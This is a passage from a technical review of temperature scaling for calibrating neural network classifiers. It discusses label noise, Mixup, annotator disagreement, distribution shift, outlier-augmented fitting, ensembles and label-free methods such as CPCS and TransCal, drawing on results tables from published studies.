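| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 4.61 | 8.78 | 8.02 | 3.54 |
| SVHN | 0% | 2.30 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| SVHN | 25% | 2.30 | 1.84 | 1.68 | 0.86 |
| SVHN | 50% | 2.30 | 4.61 | 4.18 | 1.50 |

In six of the nine rows, the scaled network's loss was above ln K, the loss from uniform guessing. Because the loss is convex in 1/T, raising the temperature further would have reduced the loss in those rows.

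Temperature scaling reduced the loss by a factor of about 1.10 in all nine rows. When a network is almost certain of every prediction, its log loss comes almost entirely from its errors and is roughly proportional to 1/T, so a factor of 1.10 suggests a temperature of about 1.1 in each row. Networks with such different error rates are very unlikely to have all needed the same slight correction.

Chidambaram and Ge don't report the fitted temperatures, so the cause is uncertain. Fitting on training images by mistake would have had the opposite effect, because the temperature falls towards zero when the model classifies all the fitting data correctly, which would have raised the test loss. Noise in the test labels but not in the validation labels would make the fitted temperatures too low, but it can't explain the CIFAR-100 row without noise.

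A search that stopped early fits the pattern well. One possible cause is the convergence fault that Berta and colleagues found in Guo and colleagues' code. Other code has similar settings: the search in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.tscaling*, for instance, takes at most 50 steps with a step-size setting of 0.01. When the loss is proportional to 1/T, a full Newton step, which such methods try to approximate, raises T by half its value, so a step scaled by 0.01 raises it by 0.5%. Starting from T = 1, twenty of these smaller steps raise T to about 1.10, and fifty raise it to about 1.28. Bisection avoids the problem, as does the similar interval search in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026).

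Chidambaram and Ge explain the small effect on ECE differently. They write that only a large temperature would have changed the ECE noticeably, and that a large temperature is not optimal for log loss. But in the six rows where the log loss is above ln K, a larger temperature would have improved the log loss as well. They also note that a uniform guesser has an ECE near zero when the classes are balanced, yet the ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 50% noise still had an ECE of 55% after scaling.

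On CIFAR-10 with 50% noise, Mixup's reported log loss is 4.19 lower than the ordinary network's. A good temperature would have brought the ordinary network's loss to 2.30 or below, leaving a difference of at most 0.54. Without noise, the ordinary network was right about three quarters of the time and nearly always certain. If all its predictions had the same logit gap, the best temperature would have given a log loss of about 1.1, against 0.82 for Mixup. Part of the remaining difference would be refinement error, because the Mixup networks were also more accurate on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On SVHN the ordinary networks were more accurate, so Mixup's lower loss there must have another source, but the tables don't show how much of that reduction a good temperature would have matched.

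The two sets of experiments also match the theorem poorly. The Gaussian data have two classes, and the mechanism in the proof needs many. Label noise may not create the kind of overlap the proof needs either. If wrong labels are spread evenly over all classes, the true probabilities are high for one class and equal for the others, which is a shape that a temperature can produce. A fair test would need many classes that are confused in small groups, and a temperature search that reaches the minimum.

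### When people disagree about the label

Overlap of that sort occurs in practice because people often disagree about the right label, but a validation set usually records only the majority's choice. Suppose that 60% of people would label each of 100 texts as sarcastic and 40% as sincere. By majority vote, all 100 are labelled sarcastic, so a model that always predicts "sarcastic" with a logit gap of 4 makes no errors, and the fitted temperature falls towards zero. If one randomly chosen person labelled each text instead, the model would be right about 60% of the time and the fitted temperature would be about 9.9. Majority voting removes the disagreement, while single labels chosen at random preserve its frequencies on average.

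*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) measured how much harm this does. For images, the study used human labels for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, about 51 per image. For language, it used two sets of sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, with 100 judgements per pair on whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. It tested three models of different sizes for each of the three datasets, giving nine configurations.

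Dogah fitted one temperature on ordinary single labels by minimising log loss, and a second, the oracle temperature, on half of the test data by minimising the Brier score against the distribution of human answers. The gap is the Brier score at the first temperature minus the Brier score at the oracle temperature, both measured on the other half of the test data.

| Data | Models, smallest to largest | Gap with temperature scaling | Gap with isotonic regression |
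|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | ResNet-18, 50 and 101 | 0.002, 0.003, 0.003 | 0.002, 0.002, 0.003 |
| Sentence pairs from SNLI | DistilBERT, BERT-base, BERT-large | 0.045, 0.050, 0.053 | 0.054, 0.055, 0.069 |
| Sentence pairs from MNLI | DistilBERT, BERT-base, BERT-large | 0.134, 0.119, 0.074 | 0.136, 0.126, 0.101 |

The average gap was 0.079 for language and 0.003 for images. The oracle temperature was higher in all nine configurations, by about 30% for images and by a factor of 2.2 to 3.5 for language. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function for each class, is far more flexible than a single temperature but showed the same pattern. The labels used for fitting therefore mattered more here than the shape of the calibration map.

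The gap is almost certain to be positive, because the oracle temperature minimises the score that defines the gap, on data from the same source. The sizes of the gaps are more informative, though disagreement may not explain all of the language gap. Dogah describes the ChaosNLI pairs as examples with substantial ambiguity, so they are probably harder than the ordinary examples on which the first temperature was fitted. Calibration against majority labels also suggests that some of the gap comes from a shift between validation and test data. If fitting to majority labels were the only cause, the first temperature should have given a lower ECE against those labels than the oracle temperature. Instead, the oracle temperature gave the lower ECE in five of the six language configurations. For DistilBERT on the MNLI pairs, the ECE was 24.1% at the first temperature and 4.1% at the oracle temperature.

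The study's oracle is itself a single temperature, so despite its title, the study is not evidence that a temperature is too simple a correction. It also does not show that these models needed different training. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) makes the corresponding correction without changing the model, by fitting the temperature to the full distribution of annotators' answers instead of the voted label. Retraining might reduce the error that remains at the oracle temperature (a Brier score of 0.14 to 0.27 for the language models), but neither study tested that.

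Dogah's models are small. The language models have 66 to 340 million parameters, and Dogah adapted each with one pass over 10,000 examples. Dogah makes no claim about the largest current models. The apparent effect of size is also doubtful. The gap grew with size on the SNLI pairs, but accuracy fell from 74.8% for DistilBERT to 53.4% for BERT-large, so the largest model was also by far the least accurate. On the MNLI pairs the gap shrank with size. Dogah sets that result aside because the models were only 50% to 53% accurate, which Dogah calls near chance, although guessing among three answers would give 33%. It is still unclear whether the gap grows or shrinks in large models that perform the task well.

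### Changing the training and fitting a temperature

Defenders of temperature scaling can reply that there is no need to choose between the two. In *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained four sizes of ResNet on four image datasets, with and without Mixup, and compared them before and after fitting a temperature. The Mixup networks had the lower ECE in nearly 60% of the comparisons before scaling, but the higher ECE in about 82% afterwards. The table shows the results for ResNet-110 with the strongest blending. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

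| Dataset | Ordinary training: ECE before and after scaling | Mixup: ECE before and after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 2.43%, 0.75% | 13.8%, 1.14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.78%, 0.83% | 10.5%, 0.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.9%, 2.64% | 7.50%, 3.02% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20.7%, 1.36% | 4.98%, 2.26% |

On SVHN and CIFAR-10, strong blending made the networks so underconfident that they needed temperature scaling more than the ordinary networks did. The differences after scaling are mostly below one percentage point, which is too small to show that Mixup does much harm, but they undermine the idea that it replaces temperature scaling. There were exceptions, such as light blending on CIFAR-100, where Mixup gave the lower ECE after scaling for all four networks.

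To find the source of the problem, Wang and colleagues also tested one variant of Mixup that blended only the labels and another that blended only the inputs. The variants with blended labels had higher ECE after scaling. Blended labels discourage confidence everywhere, much as label smoothing does. They then designed a form of Mixup that blends the inputs but recovers a separate prediction for each original example and compares it with the original label. On CIFAR-10, it kept nearly all of Mixup's gain in accuracy, and its average ECE after scaling was slightly below that of ordinary training.

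Fitting a temperature does little for a network that is already calibrated. The *Authors' response for paper "When Does Label Smoothing Help?"* goes further and says that it "will only degrade ECE". That is true of an arbitrary temperature, but a fitted one should be close to 1 and change very little. Scaling indeed barely changed the Mixup networks in Chidambaram and Ge's tables, but if the search for a temperature stopped early, this doesn't prove that they needed no correction. The Mixup network for CIFAR-10 with 50% noise still had an ECE of 16% after scaling.

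Joy and colleagues explain why learning the temperature together with the network's weights fails. Because training accuracy approaches 100%, lowering the temperature keeps reducing the training loss, and the network learns to be confident on every input. The temperature must therefore be fitted on held-out data, even when everything else about the training can be changed.

Calibrating a model during training is often impractical. Mixup requires training the network again, and it can lower accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, the strongest blending reduced the accuracy of Wang and colleagues' ResNet-110 from 48.5% to 42.6%. An engineer who downloads a finished classifier, or who receives only its probabilities, can't choose how it was trained but can still fit a temperature. Developers of language models have their own training methods for improving calibration, but most users of those models can't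 choose how they are trained either.

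## How much a shift between validation and test data costs

A temperature must be fitted on held-out data, which often come from a different source than the inputs the model later receives. Researchers have measured the resulting loss in calibration in three ways. Most compare the scaled model with the unscaled one. A few compare the fitted temperature with the one that works best on the test data, and others test whether richer calibration maps fitted on the same data lose more. These comparisons can lead to different conclusions, because a fitted temperature may be better than no scaling but still much worse than the best temperature.

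### Corrupted images and scrambled features

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) mainly compared temperature-scaled networks with unscaled ones and with methods that need more computation. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, fitted each temperature on clean images, and tested the networks on 80 damaged versions of the test images (16 kinds of damage, each at five strengths). They also trained a network to predict clicks on online adverts, using the 37 million records in the Criteo dataset, and simulated a shift by replacing some of the categorical entries with random ones.

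The table gives ECE in per cent at the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the shifted test sets. The ensemble averages the predictions of ten networks, each trained from a different random start.

| Data | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.7, 12.7, 28.8 | 2.2, 4.9, 18.0 | 3.1, 3.7, 11.0 |
| ImageNet | 5.7, 10.2, 16.4 | 3.1, 7.2, 12.9 | 2.2, 3.2, 5.3 |
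| Criteo | 4.1, 9.7, 13.5 | 5.5, 11.3, 14.9 | 4.4, 10.0, 14.1 |

Temperature scaling still helped on both image datasets, but less as the damage grew. On CIFAR-10, the scaled ECE was about 60% below the unscaled ECE at the median and less than 40% below it at the upper quartile. Ensembles did much better on heavily damaged images. Their median Brier score on CIFAR-10 was 0.299, against 0.392 with temperature scaling and 0.425 without, although part of that lead comes from the ensemble's higher accuracy. An ensemble of ten takes ten times as much computation to train and run, but Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit.

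On Criteo, scaling made the predictions worse, raising the median log loss over the shifted sets from 0.788 to 0.829. Uniform guessing would have given 0.693, and because the loss is convex in 1/T, no temperature above 1 can give more than 0.788. The scaled loss of 0.829 therefore suggests that the fitted temperature was below 1. The network was apparently underconfident on the original adverts, so the search raised its confidence, and the random entries then made it overconfident.

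In the same figures, scaling raised the loss by 0.041 compared with leaving the network unscaled. The best test temperature would have lowered the scaled loss by at least 0.136, because a very large temperature would lower it by that much.

### When scaling does worse than nothing

Shifts usually lower a network's accuracy more than its confidence, so a fitted temperature below 1 raises confidence when it should be lowered. This matters more now than in 2019, because some newer image models are underconfident before scaling and so are fitted with temperatures below 1.

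Hekler and colleagues tested such models on ImageNet images with 19 kinds of damage and on two sets of real photographs. ImageNet-V2 was collected later using the original procedure, and ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because an older network misclassified them. Without correction, the three newer models were better calibrated on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet, by 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points of ECE, because the shift cancelled part of their underconfidence. The older models were worse calibrated on ImageNet-V2, by 1.6 to 5.1 points.

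A temperature fitted on clean images removes that underconfidence before the shift can offset it. For EVA, one of the newer models, scaling raised ECE by 1.8 points at the fourth of five levels of damage and by 3.4 points at the fifth. It also raised EVA's ECE on ImageNet-V2, a mild shift. Scaling improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A, whereas it improved the calibration of the older ResNet and Vision Transformer on both. Even so, the newer models had lower ECE after scaling than the older ones, including under severe shift.

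The newer designs don't guarantee this behaviour. After Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt and another newer model, BEiT, on photographs of skin lesions, ECE rose with the amount of damage to the images, as it does in older networks. They attribute the models' robustness on ImageNet to pretraining on huge numbers of similar images.

Scaling can also make almost no difference. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 pretrained image encoders on four satellite and aerial image tasks, keeping each encoder's weights fixed and training a linear classifier on top. The researchers fitted each temperature on 400 clean images, where the classifiers were already well calibrated, with an average ECE of 3% to 4%, so there was little to correct. Adding artificial clouds at the third of five severities cut average accuracy from 84% to 34%. For encoders pretrained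 on satellite or aerial images, ECE on the cloudy images was 40.0% without scaling and 40.3% with it. For those pretrained on ordinary photographs, it was 24.1% without scaling and 25.1% with it. Nearly all the models had become overconfident, and a much higher temperature would have reduced that, but the clean images gave no indication that one was needed.

### Question answering when the accuracy changes

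In *Re-Examining Calibration*, Si, Min and colleagues (2022) measure most clearly how far a fitted temperature is from the best one for the test data, because they fitted temperatures both before and after a shift. Their system answers questions by finding passages in Wikipedia and choosing among 100 candidate answers. They tuned its temperature to minimise ECE instead of log loss, because a question may have several correct candidates or none. To create a shift, they resampled the system's answers so that 90% were right in one set and 10% in another.

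| Accuracy in validation, test | Fitted T | Test ECE, unscaled | Test ECE at fitted T | Test ECE at a T fitted at the test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 10% | 0.47 | 70.0% | 80.5% | 11.5% |
| 10%, 90% | 10 | 8.0% | 63.9% | 9.1% |

In both directions, the transferred temperature was worse than none. In the first row, scaling added about 10 points of ECE to a model that was already badly overconfident, and a temperature fitted at the right accuracy would have removed 58 points. In the second row, the unscaled model was nearly right and scaling ruined it. (The temperature of exactly 10 looks like the upper end of the search range, so a higher one might have reduced the 11.5% further.)

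Resampling by correctness leaves the confidence of each answer unchanged but multiplies or divides the odds of being right by 81 at every level of confidence. When the odds are divided, an answer that was 90% likely to be right becomes 10% likely, with no change in its logits. Few natural shifts are this extreme, so the resampling is a stress test more than a forecast.

Si and colleagues also tested milder shifts by fitting the temperature on questions that people had typed into Google and applying it to three other collections. ECE fell from 25.4% to 6.4% on trivia questions, from 41.0% to 12.5% on questions that combine two passages, and from 41.7% to 12.4% on questions written about a given paragraph. Scaling removed 70% to 75% of the error, compared with 85% on the Google questions. The shift to the last collection was still substantial, since accuracy fell from 32.9% to 12.4%. A temperature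 fitted on other data helped greatly even so, because the system was so overconfident before scaling.

### MacroCE and what it measures

Si and colleagues do not regard these reductions in ECE as a success. After scaling, nearly all the answers to the two-passage questions had a confidence between 10% and 50%, which tells a user little about which answers to trust. They propose a different measure, the macro-average calibration error:

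MacroCE = ½ × (average of 1 − confidence over right answers + average confidence over wrong answers)

On the original questions, scaling lowered ECE from 27.1% to 4.0% but MacroCE only from 43.6% to 42.5%. The reason becomes clear if we rearrange the formula:

MacroCE = ½ × (1 − [average confidence when right − average confidence when wrong])

MacroCE depends only on the difference between the average confidence in right answers and the average confidence in wrong ones. A system that assigns 33% confidence to every answer and is right a third of the time has an ECE of about zero but a MacroCE of 50%. Its MacroCE would still be 50% if it assigned 99% to every answer. A higher temperature lowers confidence in both right and wrong answers, so it may leave the difference almost unchanged.

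The rearranged formula also explains why MacroCE stayed between 44% and 48% in the 10% and 90% experiments. Changing the proportion of right answers doesn't change the average confidence among the right answers or among the wrong ones. Si and colleagues consider this stability an advantage, but it means MacroCE can't detect the damage a wrong temperature does to stated probabilities.

MacroCE isn't a proper score either. Suppose a third of all answers are right and one particular answer has a 40% chance of being right. The accurate confidence for that answer is 40%, but MacroCE is lowest if the system states 100% for every answer with a better than average chance and 0% for the rest. The method Si and colleagues designed for their measure states only 0% or 100%, depending on whether five versions of the model saved during training agree. It had a MacroCE of 31.7% and an ECE of 33.1%.

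Confidence that separates right from wrong answers is still useful to people. Si and colleagues asked 20 participants to judge 100 answers each. The participants' F1 score, which combines the share of right answers they accepted with the share of accepted answers that were right, was 0.48 with unscaled confidences, 0.54 with scaled ones and 0.58 with the new method. The study is small, but it suggests that temperature scaling helped people even though it had barely improved MacroCE.

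### Natural shifts in eight image tasks

Artificial damage and resampling may not resemble the shifts that occur in practice. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) used eight tasks with natural shifts. Their test images included chest X-rays from another collection, mammograms from other scanners, retinal photographs from other countries, tissue slides stained differently at other hospitals, wildlife photographs from new camera locations, and drawings and paintings in place of photographs. Two other tasks kept the classes the same but changed the kinds of animal or object within them. They trained 420 models, using six network designs with random starting weights and several others with pretrained encoders.

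Roschewitz and colleagues compared temperature scaling with isotonic regression, with a more flexible map that fits a separate isotonic curve for each class, and with energy-based scaling, which gives each image its own temperature. Energy-based scaling had performed best in earlier tests on artificially damaged images. But its fitting procedure uses some outlier images that belong to none of the classes, which gave it an advantage, so the researchers supplied the same outliers to the other maps.

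For temperature scaling, Roschewitz and colleagues add unlabelled images unrelated to the task to the validation set, about one for every ten validation images. They assign each added image a target of equal probability for every class, then fit one temperature to the whole set as usual. They used close-up photographs of textures for all eight tasks, including those with mammograms.

Using outliers improved calibration on shifted data in all eight tasks, as measured by both ECE and the Brier score, regardless of the network's training loss. Temperature scaling with outliers gave the most consistent results and did at least as well as energy-based scaling. When all the calibration maps used outliers, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. The earlier success of energy-based scaling therefore seems to be due more to the outliers than to the energies.

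### What the outliers do to the temperature

For one temperature, we can work out the effect of the outliers exactly. An outlier's target spreads the probability evenly, so the slope of its log loss with respect to 1/T is

expected logit − plain average of the logits

The expected logit gives more weight to the larger logits, so this slope is never negative. The slope of the validation loss is zero at the temperature fitted without outliers. Adding the outliers makes the total slope positive, which moves the minimum to a lower 1/T, so the fitted temperature can only rise.

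The earlier two-class model has a logit gap of 4 and an accuracy of 90% on 1,000 validation examples. Adding 100 outliers that also receive a gap of 4 lowers the best-fitting confidence from 90% to (900 + 50)/1,100, or 86.4%, and raises the temperature from 1.82 to 2.17.

| Test accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy without outliers | Gap with outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 points | 16.4 points |
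| 90% (no shift) | 0 | 3.6 points |
| 99% | 9 points | 12.6 points |

The outliers help when test accuracy is below about 88% and hurt when it is higher. With 500 outliers instead of 100, the confidence would drop to 76.7%, which would suit a severe shift but make the predictions badly underconfident if no shift occurred.

The method therefore assumes that the test data will be harder than the validation data. The textures contain no information about the shift, which fits Roschewitz and colleagues' finding that it didn't matter how closely they resembled the task's images. A higher temperature helped in all eight tasks, which also indicates that ordinary temperature scaling had typically left the networks overconfident, with a fitted temperature below the best one for the test data. Roschewitz and colleagues don't report how far below it was.

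In five of the eight tasks, Roschewitz and colleagues found that the maps that did best on shifted images did worse on unshifted ones, sometimes by a lot. The best number of outliers varied from task to task. The researchers settled on a tenth because, for most maps and tasks, no other number improved calibration on one kind of data without worsening it on the other. An engineer who expects little shift has no reason to add outliers.

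Lehmann and colleagues found a similar trade-off in the satellite experiments when they used a Gaussian-process classifier, which averages over many possible classifiers. It roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 3.6% to 10.8%.

### Training losses and pretrained models

Changing the training loss can also lower a network's confidence. Roschewitz and colleagues compared ordinary log loss with label smoothing, with entropy regularisation (which rewards uncertain predictions), with both together, and with focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently. Without a calibration map, the combination of label smoothing and entropy regularisation had the lowest ECE on shifted images in seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score in six. In two tasks, its ECE was half that of ordinary log loss.

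Once a calibration map was applied, none of the special losses was consistently better than ordinary training, which agrees with the earlier results for Mixup. Someone who can fit a temperature, adding outliers to the fitting data if a shift is likely, doesn't need the special losses.

Networks that started from large pretrained encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2 were better calibrated on shifted images than networks trained from scratch, whichever calibration map was applied afterwards. The encoders' larger size doesn't explain this, because larger networks trained from scratch tended to be worse calibrated. Temperature scaling with outliers still gave the pretrained networks their best average calibration over shifted and unshifted images in six of the eight tasks.

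The kind of pretraining seems to matter too. In Lehmann and colleagues' experiments, encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images had a higher average ECE than those pretrained on ordinary photographs for all three kinds of damage at all five severities, although the two groups were equally well calibrated on clean images. The groups also differ in design and size, so the pretraining images may not be the cause. Calibration on clean images was no help in choosing an encoder either, since the rank correlation between the encoders' ECE on clean images and under moderate cloud was only 0.07.

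### Ensembles and the order of calibration

Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles of just three networks were better calibrated under natural shifts than single networks with any of the maps, confirming what Ovadia and colleagues had found on damaged images. Fitting a temperature to each network before averaging the predictions gave lower ECE on shifted images, while fitting one to the averaged predictions gave lower ECE on unshifted images in five tasks.

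A likely explanation is that averaging lowers confidence. If one network gives cat 90% and another gives dog 90%, the average is an even split, and an ensemble can never be more confident than its members are on average. Members that are each calibrated on unshifted images therefore tend to form a slightly underconfident ensemble. On shifted images the members disagree more often, so confidence falls further where accuracy has also fallen. Fitting a single temperature to the ensemble on unshifted images removes the slight underconfidence there.

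This would also explain why outliers, which helped single networks, often made ensembles worse on shifted images, notably in the retinal, mammogram and tissue tasks. The outliers lower confidence a second time. For an ensemble, Roschewitz and colleagues recommend ordinary temperature scaling of each member before averaging. Doing this with pretrained models gave the best results in their study.

Ensembles help only if their members make different mistakes. Lehmann and colleagues averaged five classifiers that shared a fixed encoder, so cloud distorted the inputs to all five in the same way. For one encoder, the ensemble lowered ECE by 2.6 points at the third level of cloud severity and raised it by 2.7 points at the fifth.

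### Whether richer maps lose more

A more flexible calibration map can fit the validation data more closely, so its calibration might worsen more when the test data differ. Hekler and colleagues found some evidence for this. Isotonic regression and splines did better than temperature scaling on clean ImageNet images, but their lead shrank as the damage to the images increased. For the Vision Transformer at the highest level of damage, temperature scaling had the lower ECE. The more flexible maps lost their advantage, but in most cases they didn't become clearly worse than temperature scaling.

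The natural shifts support a similar conclusion. Roschewitz and colleagues found no significant differences in ECE on shifted images among maps fitted without outliers, or among maps fitted with them. This doesn't prove that the maps are equally good, because the test compared dozens of combinations of loss and map and would miss small differences. However, the map with a separate curve for each class can change the predicted class, and it tended to lower accuracy on both shifted and unshifted images.

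*When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for these similar losses. It studies classifiers that label the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations, and derives a formula that predicts the best test temperature with an average error of 0.11. Some calibration maps for these classifiers give each node its own temperature. But a map fitted before the shift matches confidence to the old accuracy at every node, so it fails in the same direction as a single temperature. According to the paper, separate temperatures help only if the shift affects some nodes more than others and the map has a signal of which ones.

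Roschewitz and colleagues tested density-aware calibration, which uses one such signal for images. It adjusts each image's temperature according to how far the network's internal features are from those of known examples. It substantially improved calibration on mammograms from other scanners, worsened it for some maps on the tissue slides, and had little effect on several other tasks.

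## Whether the temperature can be adjusted for shifted data without labels

A hospital with a new scanner has thousands of images long before anyone confirms the diagnoses. Such unlabelled data alone do not determine the best test temperature. In the earlier model with a constant logit gap of 4, the best test temperature changed with the test accuracy even though the logits stayed the same. An engineer who sees only the logits must therefore assume something about how accuracy changes.

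Adjusting the temperature for shifted data without labels requires little more than an estimate of the accuracy on that data. An engineer who knew the accuracy could adjust T until the average confidence matched it, as in expectation consistency. UTDC, a method in Penso's *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2025), estimates the accuracy on the new data from the accuracy on the old data and the differences between the old and new data, then fits the temperature to that estimate. Penso also reports that existing label-free methods often fail, particularly when the old and new data are very different. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detection in new settings, still lists calibration without labels from the new setting as an open question.

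Without a shift, labels matter less. *Unsupervised Temperature Scaling* (Mozafari, Gomes and colleagues, 2019) replaces them with the network's own predictions. An input counts as an example of class k if the network predicts k, or if it predicts another class but gives k an unusually high probability. Ambiguous inputs can therefore count towards two classes, which stops the fit from treating every prediction as correct. The resulting temperature gave a lower log loss than the one fitted with labels in eight of eleven tests. This is suspiciously good, because a labelled fit on a fifth of the test images should come very close to the lowest log loss that any temperature can reach. For one CIFAR-10 network, fitting with labels gave a temperature of 3.23 and a log loss of 0.301, while fitting without them gave 2.67 and 0.268, so the labelled search probably missed the minimum. The method also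 assumes that the test data resemble the training data. In the logit-gap model, it would return the same temperature at 70% accuracy as at 99%.

### Weighting the validation examples

Suppose that the mix of inputs changes but the chance of each label for a given input does not. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The validation set then holds the right information in the wrong proportions, and weights can correct the proportions:

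expected test loss = average over validation data of w(x) × loss, with w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

Here p(x) and q(x) are the densities of input x in the validation and test data. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) states this as a theorem. The proof multiplies and divides by p(x) inside the average over test inputs, which works because the expected loss at each x is the same in both sources.

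As an example, suppose the logit-gap model classifies sharp and blurred photographs.

| Photographs | Share of validation data | Share of test data | Weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 80% | 20% | 0.25 | 95% |
| Blurred | 20% | 80% | 4 | 70% |

The unweighted validation accuracy is 90%, which gives the earlier temperature of 1.82. The weighted accuracy is 75%, the same as the test accuracy, and the temperature rises to 3.64. But the weights make the estimate less precise. By a standard formula, (Σw)²/Σw², 1,000 weighted examples give about as much precision as 308 unweighted ones.

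The correction fails if the labels change for given inputs. If the new blurred photographs are harder and the model gets only 50% of them right, test accuracy is 59%, but the weighted estimate remains 75%.

Weighting also fails if the validation set lacks a kind of input that is common in the test data. If it has no blurred photographs, every validation example gets the same weight, and the fitted temperature gives 95% confidence on test data where the model is right 75% of the time. If 1% of the validation photographs are blurred, the weights can be computed, but the estimate depends heavily on a few examples. In a set of 1,000, the ten blurred photographs carry four fifths of the total weight, so one extra mistake among them lowers the estimated accuracy by eight points.

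Real images don't come sorted into two groups, so an engineer has to estimate the weights as well. The usual way is to train a second classifier, the discriminator, to tell validation inputs from test inputs. If it is trained on equal numbers of both and gives an input the probability g of coming from the validation source, the weight is (1 − g)/g. When g is small, a slight change in g changes the weight a lot. At g = 0.02 the weight is 49, and at g = 0.01 it is 99.

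Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, turned this into a calibration method that later papers call CPCS. They train a discriminator on the network's internal features, calibrate it with its own temperature, and then fit the classifier's temperature to the weighted Brier score. Their theory assumes that no weight exceeds some bound U. The guarantee weakens quickly as U grows, because it multiplies the discriminator's error by a factor proportional to (1 + U)⁴, which is 625 when U is 4 and about 43 million when U is 80.

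Park and colleagues also train a new layer of features that makes the two sources hard to tell apart, in order to keep the weights small. This is a form of domain adaptation, in which a network trains on labelled data from one source and unlabelled data from another. The table gives ECE in per cent on the test source. MNIST and USPS are collections of handwritten digits, and SVHN contains the house numbers. In the last row, the shift is from camera photographs of office objects to pictures from Amazon.

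| Validation → test data | Unscaled | Plain temperature scaling | Weights only | Weights and new features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS → MNIST | 42.4 | 36.9 | 7.7 | 10.6 |
| MNIST → USPS | 21.3 | 12.2 | 15.9 | 10.9 |
| SVHN → MNIST | 33.9 | 28.6 | 26.1 | 21.6 |
| MNIST → SVHN | 60.0 | 10.3 | 25.5 | 8.6 |
| Camera → Amazon | 35.1 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 21.3 |

Using weights alone helped greatly in the first row, but did worse than plain temperature scaling in two others. In the shift from MNIST to SVHN, very few of the handwritten digits resembled house numbers, and the estimated weights varied a lot between runs.

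In the last row, plain scaling nearly doubled the error. The network was right on 30% of the Amazon pictures, so its confidence after scaling must have averaged about 96%. The validation set had only 74 photographs, and the network probably misclassified few or none of them, which would drive the temperature towards zero. Weights cannot help there, since a set without errors still has none after weighting. The new features helped even without weights (21.4%), but they also replace the layers that produce the confidence, so the last column does not show what a temperature can do for the original logits.

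### Smaller weights and a comparison with labelled test data

Wang, Long and colleagues (2020) tried to limit large weights directly in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*. Their method, TransCal, minimises a weighted ECE and raises every weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.5, a weight of 80 becomes about 9. TransCal also corrects the error estimate using quantities whose averages should be known. For example, the weights should average 1, so a sample in which they average 1.3 probably gives a distorted estimate.

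TransCal chooses λ and T together, taking the pair with the lowest estimated error. This needs no labels from the test source, but the λ that minimizes the estimated error isn't necessarily the one that makes the estimate most accurate.

Wang and colleagues also fitted a temperature using labels from the test source, which shows how much a label-free method could have gained. The table gives ECE in per cent. CDAN, MDD and MCD are domain adaptation methods. Office-Home contains everyday objects in four visual styles, VisDA moves from computer-generated images to photographs, and the reviews cover four kinds of Amazon product.

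| Test data | Unscaled | Plain temperature scaling | CPCS | TransCal | Temperature fitted with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, CDAN | 26.8 | 16.8 | 19.8 | 13.5 | 6.2 |
| Office-Home, MDD | 22.7 | 17.5 | 18.0 | 11.6 | 6.1 |
| VisDA, MCD | 25.7 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| ImageNet to sketches, MDD | 19.7 | 14.7 | 14.2 | 8.1 | 4.7 |
| Product reviews | 16.7 | 9.2 | not reported | 5.9 | 2.2 |

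The last column roughly separates the error caused by using the wrong temperature from the error caused by using only one. On Office-Home with CDAN, about 10.6 points of the scaled error came from the wrong temperature, and most of the remaining 6.2 points would remain at any temperature. On these data, the choice of temperature mattered more than the restriction to a single one. TransCal removed between about 30% and 70% of the avoidable error in the five rows, while CPCS removed almost none of it and sometimes added to it.

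The column also supports labelling a few test examples where possible. In the logit-gap model, 100 labelled examples from a source with 70% accuracy would bring the stated confidence to within about five points (one standard error) of the true accuracy, whereas the temperature from the old validation set misses by 20 points.

### Damaging the validation images

Another approach is to make the validation data harder and keep their labels. Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2021), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, add random noise to the validation images. They use ten levels of noise, chosen so that accuracy falls in even steps from its normal value to chance, and fit one temperature to the whole noisy set. They need no data from the test source, but they assume that the noisy set is about as hard as the test data will be.

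Tomani and colleagues tested eleven networks on kinds of damage they had not used for fitting, such as rotation, blur and fog. Fitting the temperature on the noisy validation set gave a lower average ECE than fitting it on the clean one for nine of the networks. ECE fell from 15.8% to 5.3% for VGG19 on CIFAR-10, and from 4.4% to 2.4% for DenseNet169 on ImageNet. But it hardly changed for ResNet50 on ImageNet, and for VGG19 on ImageNet it rose from 4.5% to 9.3%, worse than the 5.7% without scaling. The paper says that its approach did better for every architecture, but its own figures for temperature scaling contradict this.

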